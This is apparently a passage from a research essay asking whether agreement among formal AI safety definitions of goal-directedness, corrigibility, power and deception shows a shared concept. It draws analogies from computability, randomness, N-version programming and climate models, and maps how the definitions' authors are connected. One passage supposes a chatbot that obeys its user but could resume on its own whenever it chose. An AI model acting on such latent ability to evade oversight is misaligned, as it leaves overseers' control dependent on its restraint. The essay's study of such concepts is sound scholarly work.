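Full independence may be too strict a requirement. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen granules jiggling in water. He saw the same motion with pollen from other plants, and then with powdered minerals and a fragment of the Sphinx. Schupbach points out in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that these experiments were far from independent. They shared most of their set-up, so if one was misleading, the others probably were too.

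Schupbach argues that they still counted because each removed a rival explanation. Testing other pollens showed that the shape of the first granules was not responsible, and testing minerals showed that the motion did not need a vital force in living matter. On this account, a new method adds support if the favoured hypothesis predicts the same result as before and some surviving rival predicts a different one. The new method can otherwise be almost identical to the old ones.

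For definitions, this suggests asking what else could explain the agreement. If they could agree because they all represent systems as causal graphs, another definition that uses causal graphs adds little evidence, however different it is in other ways. A definition that doesn't use them would be more informative.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that Schupbach's account works for most comparisons of models. Brown's experiments detected motion in the real world, which the movement of molecules explains. But if several models predict that a treatment will eradicate a disease, the treatment's real effectiveness doesn't by itself explain their predictions, any more than an event by itself explains a news report about it. The explanation also requires that the models reliably predict whether the treatment works. Harris argues that one cannot claim this when the models make incompatible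 assumptions about the disease.

Even if there is a natural notion of goal-directedness, it explains the agreement between definitions only if they track it reliably. Comparing the definitions with one another doesn't show that they do, so that requires a separate argument.

### Computability

The definitions of computability from the 1930s are the best-known success, though they were only partly independent. Alonzo Church and his student Stephen Kleene worked on Church's definition at Princeton. Kurt Gödel lectured there in 1934 on the *general recursive functions*, which can be calculated from systems of equations. He had adapted this definition from a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. Kleene attended the lectures and soon proved that Church's and Gödel's definitions cover the same functions. Alan Turing, in Cambridge, England, reached his definition before he saw Church's, then added a proof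 that the two were equivalent. Emil Post, in New York, knew Church's work but not Turing's, and described a procedure very like Turing's machine.

According to a letter by Church, Gödel called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" when they discussed it in 1934. The proof that it was equivalent to Gödel's own general recursive functions did not persuade Gödel that either captured everything a person can calculate by rote, but Turing's paper did. Turing began with a person who calculates on squared paper, can distinguish only finitely many symbols and states of mind, and can look at and change only a few squares at a time. He then argued that a simple machine can imitate every step this person takes. This argument connects the definition to the informal notion, which a proof of equivalence does not do.

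Gödel had good reason to hesitate, because equivalent definitions can share an omission. The *primitive recursive functions* are a smaller class that mathematicians build from simple functions by substitution and a restricted kind of repetition. Programs that fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop begins compute exactly the same class. These two definitions come from different fields, yet both leave out a function that Wilhelm Ackermann described in 1928, which anyone can calculate by following its rules. Testing the definitions against Ackermann's function reveals this gap, whereas further proofs that they are equivalent would not.

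### Randomness

Some definitions of a random sequence are equivalent, but other closely related ones are not. In 1939, Jean Ville found a fault in an early definition based only on frequencies. He constructed a sequence of coin tosses that had the right share of heads in every subsequence the definition covered, but in which the running share of heads never fell below one half. With a fair coin, that share would sometimes fall below one half.

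Later definitions started from three ideas. Per Martin-Löf proposed in 1966 that a random sequence should pass every statistical test that a program can carry out. Others required that no program could compress any opening stretch by more than a fixed number of bits, or that no gambler could win without limit by betting on the next toss. In the early 1970s, Claus-Peter Schnorr, Leonid Levin and others showed that suitable versions of all three pick out exactly the same sequences.

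For the betting definition to match the others, "suitable" strategies must include those for which a program produces better and better lower estimates of the winnings but may never settle on the exact amount. Schnorr objected that nobody could bet like this. If a program has to calculate every stake exactly, fewer strategies are available, so more sequences count as random. Still more count as random if the winnings must also grow at a rate that a program can specify in advance.

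This last notion, *Schnorr randomness*, also has equivalent definitions in terms of tests and compression, so counting equivalent definitions does not decide between it and Martin-Löf's notion. The researchers were not isolated from one another either. Martin-Löf had studied with Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, Levin was Kolmogorov's student, and they all relied on the theory of computability. The equivalence does show that three different ideas about randomness pick out the same sequences once everyone has made the same choice about what programs must be able to do.

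### Programs that failed together

Keeping researchers apart is not enough to make their errors independent. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this on software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. In *N-version programming*, several people write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs all of them and takes a majority vote on their outputs. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

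In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on the same million inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs on which at least two failed.

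*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to their causes. Some programmers made the same logical mistake at a difficult point in the problem. Other programs contained different mistakes but failed on the same inputs, because those inputs were difficult for several parts of the calculation. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes, such as using different programming languages, would do little to prevent such failures.

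The common source of error here was the problem itself. People who define power, for example, may independently overlook that having more options does not help someone who cannot find the right one. N-version programming is also attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. If the same language model writes every version, its training is another common source of error.

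### Climate models that share code

Climate scientists have tried to measure how much their models depend on one another. Several research centres maintain more than one model, and models from different centres often share components (Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle, 2019, *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*). In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that 24 leading models contained about as much information as eight independent ones.

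Jewson and Hawkins (2018), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, calculated how similarity between models affects UK temperature forecasts from 15 models. If every pair of models has correlation r, the variance estimated from their spread has to be divided by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 doubles the variance, and one of 0.75 quadruples it. They say that nobody knows the true correlation and that it might even be 0.99, which would multiply the variance by 100. They don't think this is a reason to doubt that temperatures will rise, since shared methods do not suggest an error in either particular direction. The models' agreement about *how much* temperatures will rise deserves less confidence.

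Averaging over more models reduces the errors peculiar to each model but not the errors common to all of them. Sansom and colleagues therefore include a separate term for the difference between the real climate and the models as a group, and assume that it is at least as uncertain as the differences among the models. They cannot estimate this term for the future because the future climate has not been observed. Comparing definitions of goal-directedness is harder still, because no one has ever measured the true goal-directedness of anything. The evidence for independence has to come from how researchers arrived at the definitions and how the definitions behave on new cases.

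### Tests of independence

Agreement between researchers is stronger evidence when they set out to solve different problems. Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from one specification and made mistakes in the same places. Church's and Turing's definitions of computability agreed, although Church's system began as part of a new foundation for logic and Turing's came from analysing how a person calculates. Similarly, agreement between a definition of deception made for fireflies and one made for language models would be stronger evidence than agreement between two made for language models.

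The definitions should also use different formalisms, because a formalism can introduce errors. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (Sansom, Cummins et al., 2022) examined a very simple climate model that divides the atmosphere and ocean into three boxes. Researchers had fitted it separately to 16 full climate models, using simulations of a sudden rise in carbon dioxide. When Sansom and colleagues used the fitted versions to reproduce the full models' results for more realistic emissions, the temperature errors were often larger than six standard deviations and tended to be in the same direction. The 16 fits used different data, but they all left out the same processes because they all used the three-box model. Similarly, two definitions that both require a fixed list of variables may agree about a system only because the list leaves out something important.

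How much agreement counts as evidence also depends on who chose the test cases, and when. Researchers usually adjust a definition until it handles the familiar examples, so agreement on those examples may show only that everyone knew them. Climate modellers face the same difficulty because they tune their models to match past climate. Jewson and Hawkins suggest tuning each model only on data up to a date such as 1980, then comparing its forecasts with what happened afterwards. Researchers who compare definitions could similarly publish a list of new cases before anyone applies the definitions to them.

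Agreement on surprising cases is much stronger evidence than agreement on easy ones. Almost any definition will count a mouse as goal-directed if it finds the cheese wherever the cheese is. Suppose each of three definitions would do so with probability 0.9 if there is a single notion of goal-directedness and 0.85 if there is not. Even if the definitions are independent, their agreement multiplies the odds that there is a single notion by only 1.2. If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.1, as they might be for a surprising verdict, the factor is 729. It is still 16 if there is a 50% chance that the definitions share a common source. This last figure assumes that a common source does not itself make the surprising verdict more likely. If it does, the verdict is no longer surprising, and agreement on it no longer carries extra weight.

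Finally, researchers can drop an assumption that the definitions share and see whether they still agree. Four of the measures of goal-directedness give the mouse that flees the cheese about as high a score as the one that seeks it. Few people would have guessed this, but it isn't strong evidence of a shared notion, because each measure, in its own way, treats a goal and its opposite almost alike. Signed MEG drops that assumption and no longer gives the two mice similar scores.

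## How independent the existing definitions are

Tom Everitt, a researcher at Google DeepMind, helped write four of the definitions compared so far: Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, MEG, shutdown instructability, and Ward's account of deception. All four represent systems as causal graphs. If they agree about a case, that may be because they share his way of setting up problems. Other definitions share no author but start from the same philosopher's ideas or the same list of requirements.

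### Where the definitions came from

| Definition | Institutions | Formal framework | Ideas it builds on | Ties to other definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues: agents and devices | DeepMind, University of Sussex | Bayesian comparison of programs | Dennett's intentional stance | Orseau also co-wrote a variant of utility indifference |
| Kenton and colleagues: systems that adapt | Mainly DeepMind | Causal graphs with mechanism variables | Dennett, cybernetics | MacDermott and Everitt are co-authors |
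| MacDermott and colleagues: MEG | Imperial College London, Oxford, Google DeepMind | Causal influence diagrams | Dennett, maximum-entropy methods for inferring goals | Everitt is a co-author; thanks to Carey, Orseau and Ward; another mouse and cheese |
| Xu and Rivera: G | UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech | MDPs | Dennett | Simplifies Orseau's and Kosoy's measures; uses clues from POWER |
| Carey and Everitt: shutdown instructability | Oxford, DeepMind | Causal influence diagrams | Soares and colleagues' informal list | Non-obstruction comes from Turner; thanks to Dennis, Soares and Fox, a co-author of MEG |
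| Ward and colleagues: deception | Mainly Imperial College London | Causal games | Earlier accounts of intention | Everitt is a co-author; uses Kenton's definition of an agent |
| Turner and colleagues: POWER | Oregon State University and others | MDPs | Power as the ability to achieve many goals | Turner also proposed non-obstruction |
| Oberman: guaranteed value | McGill, Mila, LawZero | MDPs | Blackwell's ordering, republican freedom | Discusses POWER, empowerment, and Heitzig and Potham's measure |

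All four definitions of goal-directedness in the table draw on Dennett. Kenton and colleagues say that theirs may be an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how one reads Dennett, and they treat Orseau's definition as another interpretation of the same idea. They also note that their definition closely matches Scott Garrabrant's from 2021, which describes agency as a kind of backwards causality. They may have reached theirs independently, but the match alone doesn't show this, because Garrabrant's came first and they knew of it when they wrote their paper.

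Most definitions of corrigibility go back to the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. Carey and Everitt compare their conditions with that paper's informal list item by item. Their obedience condition covers the requirement to accept shutdown. They also require that a shutdown request lead to an actual shutdown, which covers working safety measures, and that shutdown include any systems the AI has created, which covers successors. Only the ban on manipulation has no exact counterpart. The conditions overlap with the list because Carey and Everitt set out to stay close to it. They say a direct formalisation of corrigibility would probably need a formal account of intention, and point to the work of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which Ward and colleagues also discuss.

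The definitions share test cases too. Orseau and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Virgo and colleagues all use Dennett's thermostat as an example. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that researchers have long disagreed about whether thermostats and guided torpedoes are agents or only behave as if they were. Agreement on the thermostat would be weak evidence that the definitions converge, since everyone knew about it before choosing a definition.

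The acknowledgements are weaker evidence of a common source, because a colleague who comments on a draft may correct a proof without influencing the definition. But researchers who had worked on three other definitions in the table commented on MEG, so it was not developed in isolation from those definitions.

### Definitions that began in other fields

Several definitions began outside AI safety, but none seems equivalent to an alignment definition except where researchers in one field borrowed from the other.

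Empowerment was introduced in 2005 in research on artificial life, which studies simulated organisms and robots. It cannot be based on POWER, which came later, but the two measures can rank positions differently. Heitzig and Potham proved a bound that connects empowerment with their own measure of human power, but they knew about empowerment and were looking for a connection.

Signalling theory also has a separate history, since Skyrms and the philosophers who followed him were mostly concerned with animals. Ward's definition and Fallis and Lewis's agree without qualification on only two of the six deception cases in the earlier table, both among the easier ones: the true but misleading statement and the role that the user knows is fiction. They give opposite results on the war game, Ward's main example. The survey by Chen and colleagues uses ideas from signalling theory, so its agreement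 with that theory is not independent.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner developed their account of intention as part of a theory of moral responsibility. Ward and colleagues proved that one of that account's two notions of intention implies their own definition, but they already knew the earlier account and used the same kind of causal model. Sahbane and colleagues list their definition of intention as one in a series of related proposals.

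Biehl and Virgo's work belongs to a research programme on "as-if" agency, or when an observer can treat a physical process as having beliefs and goals. It uses a different formalism from the causal definitions, but it also starts from Dennett. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) moves away from the alignment definitions by questioning whether optimal behaviour for some task can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents.

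Researchers who test AI agents mostly measure skill, so their scores offer little support for the alignment definitions. *Defining AI Agents* describes goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. It also covers navigation, which it calls goal-directed movement. A common navigation score is 0 if the agent fails, and otherwise the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. Orseau's traveller that reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 would score 0.55, although Orseau's method gives a probability of almost 1 that it is an agent. The mouse that always runs away from the cheese would score 0, although its MEG is the maximum.

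### Three cases of agreement

The table applies the tests from the previous section to the three clearest cases of agreement.

| Agreement | Separate origins? | Different formalisms? | Surprising? | Evidence for a single natural notion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared template for goal-directedness | No | Yes | No | Weak |
| Equivalence with non-obstruction | No | No | Partly | Weak |
| Common ordering of power | Partly | Yes | No | Slightly stronger |

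The measures of Orseau and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues, and Xu and Rivera all test whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a rival description does. The researchers inherited this idea from earlier work. All three papers credit Dennett, Xu and Rivera call their definition similar to a simplified version of Orseau's and Kosoy's, and MacDermott and colleagues name Orseau's as the most closely related work. The measures use different mathematics, so the idea is not a by-product of causal graphs or of MDPs, but the researchers were trying to solve the same problem from the same starting point.

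Kosoy's measure fits the template least well. Xu and Rivera explain it in terms of Solomonoff's prior and Kolmogorov complexity, without mentioning Dennett. This single exception is weak evidence that the template came from Dennett and not from something that any good definition must contain.

The link between MEG and Kosoy's variant g′ is more surprising, but it appears only when both measures are given the same goal and baseline instead of each using its own.

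Turner proposed non-obstruction to explain why corrigibility is appealing. Carey and Everitt then formalised both in one causal model and chose the restriction on human values under which the two are equivalent. Their theorem is valid, but it doesn't show that independent lines of research arrived at the same notion of control.

The republican idea of freedom, which Oberman takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, gives a different result. Suppose a chatbot always obeys a vigilant user but could open a new window and carry on whenever it chose. It is non-obstructive, because its actual policy never uses this ability. On Pettit's view, the user is still not free, because their control depends on the chatbot's restraint. Overseers who don't know which policy a system follows can't answer this concern by arguing that a program with a fixed policy has no will of its own to restrain.

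The common ordering of power has the most varied history. In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell ranked one experiment at least as high as another if everyone, whatever their utility function, can make decisions at least as well with its results. Oberman ranks states in the same way and credits Blackwell. Turner and colleagues had already proved that, for most reward distributions, a state has at least as much POWER as another if its futures contain a copy of the other's. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses decision trees instead. One tree gives at least as much power as another if the probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can choose from at its start include all those available at the start of the other. The paper also defines a stricter kind of inclusion, because extra options do not help an agent that already has its favourite.

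Some of this agreement holds by definition, because Oberman considers only measures that respect inclusion. Agreement is more informative when a measure designed for another purpose also respects inclusion. The best example is empowerment, which was invented in a different field two decades before Ji and colleagues showed that a version of it respects inclusion.

But that result is not very surprising either. An ideal agent can ignore extra options, so most sensible measures of what it can achieve will rank a set of options at least as high as any of its subsets. Measures for people who make mistakes need not do this, as the long menu example showed. The agreement therefore supports the modest shared idea that more options do not reduce an ideal agent's power, but leaves open how to compare different kinds of options.

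### Disagreement among colleagues

MacDermott and Everitt helped to write *Discovering Agents*, then criticised its definition in their paper on MEG. They knew the earlier definition well, so they probably did not misunderstand it. The dispute over mechanism variables also shows that two papers can share authors, a formalism and Dennett's influence and still use different definitions. Researchers still have to decide, for instance, whether a system must adapt to new circumstances to meet the definition.

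The possibility that definitions share a source can weaken the evidence from agreement without weakening the evidence from disagreement. In the earlier example, each of three definitions gives the expected verdict with probability 0.9 if there is a single notion and 0.3 if there is not. The probability of a split verdict is then 0.27 if there is a single notion and 0.63 if there is not, so a split divides the odds of a single notion by about 2.3. This figure stays the same if the definitions may share a source, because definitions that copied one another would not split. But an even chance of a common source reduces the factor by which agreement on the expected verdict multiplies those odds from 27 to about 5.

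Researchers' incentive to publish definitions that differ from earlier ones limits this argument, because it makes splits more likely whether or not there is a single notion. Definitions may also split because they serve different purposes. Kenton and colleagues wanted to find the agents in a causal model, whereas MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure how strongly a given policy pursues a goal.

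### Co-authorship and citation in AI safety

The authors in the ancestry table may be more closely connected than is typical in AI safety. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science PhD students, mapped co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single network, in which a chain of co-authors connects any two people. Fewer than 10% of the authors had several affiliations, but they made up more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for *betweenness*, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest chain between two others.

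These figures probably overstate how closely researchers work together. The students selected papers that the community regards as important, and readers objected that 200 was too few. The papers average about nine distinct authors each, and a long author list connects people who may never have discussed an idea together. The students chose not to analyse citations, partly because it is often unclear whether a citation is approving or critical.

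Other studies examine the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics, which covers issues such as fairness and accountability. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The share was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher.

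These three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if every collaboration is between two safety researchers, two ethics researchers, or one of each. Under that assumption, random pairing would put about 51% of collaborations within a single field. However, just over half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had published work that matched keywords from both fields, so the result may depend on how the calculation classifies these authors.

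Roytburg and Miller also report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, compared with 52.9% when they assigned the field labels at random. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, although they present it as a sign that a few people connect the fields. A chain of up to five collaborations connects only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is a clearer sign that the fields are separate.

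Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify 3,555 papers by how far they engaged with the other field. The model classified 95.4% of them as disengaged. The classification measures engagement rather than citations, so a paper that cites the other field only in passing still scores low.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who ignore a neighbouring field may "rediscover" its concepts without citing them. Such rediscovery wastes effort, but it could provide the independent evidence that the definitions in the table lack. Roytburg and Miller point out that AI ethics research on accountability and AI safety research on oversight both concern reliable human supervision. If an ethics researcher who had never read Soares and colleagues arrived at a formal condition equivalent to corrigibility, the match would be stronger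 evidence of convergence than another match within AI safety. No published comparison of this kind seems to exist.

But a missing citation does not prove independence. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a study of a leading machine learning conference, observes that similar papers often target the same benchmark and so reflect a common predecessor. It adds that preprints circulate well before conference deadlines, so researchers have time to learn of parallel work and cite it.

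The papers on goal-directedness cite one another. MacDermott et al. and Xu and Rivera both cite the definitions by Orseau, Kenton, and Biehl and Virgo. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a broader pattern in which researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community, leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

### Could AI models supply independent definitions?

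One could instead ask several AI models for new definitions, but they may not provide different perspectives. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (August 2026), Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues gave sixteen language models from ten families the same fifteen psychotherapy cases. Each model worked alone, chose from ten therapeutic frameworks, and wrote an interpretation of each case. The researchers told the models to commit to a clinical view rather than give a neutral consensus.

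The researchers analysed 7,082 interpretations with the Vendi Score, which estimates the number of distinct texts in a collection. For sixteen texts, the score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 16 if they have nothing in common. Texts from sixteen different models scored 1.69 on average. If every pair of texts were equally similar, their similarity would be about 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Texts from repeated runs of a single model scored 1.43, so using sixteen models instead of one added only 0.26.

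The comparison with 1.43 is more informative than the low score, because all the texts were in Spanish, followed the same template and had similar lengths, which makes them more alike whichever model wrote them. The score also measures similarity, not independence, so sixteen mathematicians who separately solved the same equation would score close to 1.

The psychotherapy cases have no single correct answer, so correctness is a weaker explanation for the similarity. Training on overlapping data is a plausible cause. Vega-Barbas and colleagues also cite research showing that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. Shared errors are better evidence of a common source than shared correct answers are.

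They also designed some cases to allow several interpretations, but how much the models disagreed did not correspond to how open a case was. So even if models agree on a definition of a disputed concept such as goal-directedness, the concept may still be unclear.

Still, the figure of 1.69 does not apply to formal definitions. Signed and unsigned MEG differ by one factor in a formula, so their descriptions would look almost identical, but they give the fleeing mouse opposite scores. Church's and Turing's definitions of computability cover the same functions, although they look very different. To count distinct definitions, researchers would have to apply them to test cases or prove them equivalent. The figure may also depend on how the study was set up. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning where possible, and the panel's two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet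 4.5, are well behind the company's current ones.

A model's definitions would probably also share sources with the existing ones. Models learn from public text, which probably includes Dennett, Soares and colleagues, and many of the papers in the ancestry table. A better experiment would be to train a model without this literature, give it examples of behaviour, and ask it to define the difference between them. Even then, the model would absorb some human ideas about goals and control from ordinary language.

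AI models can help with proofs and counterexamples even if they are not independent. If a model finds a system that satisfies one definition but not another, the two definitions are not equivalent, regardless of what the model was trained on.
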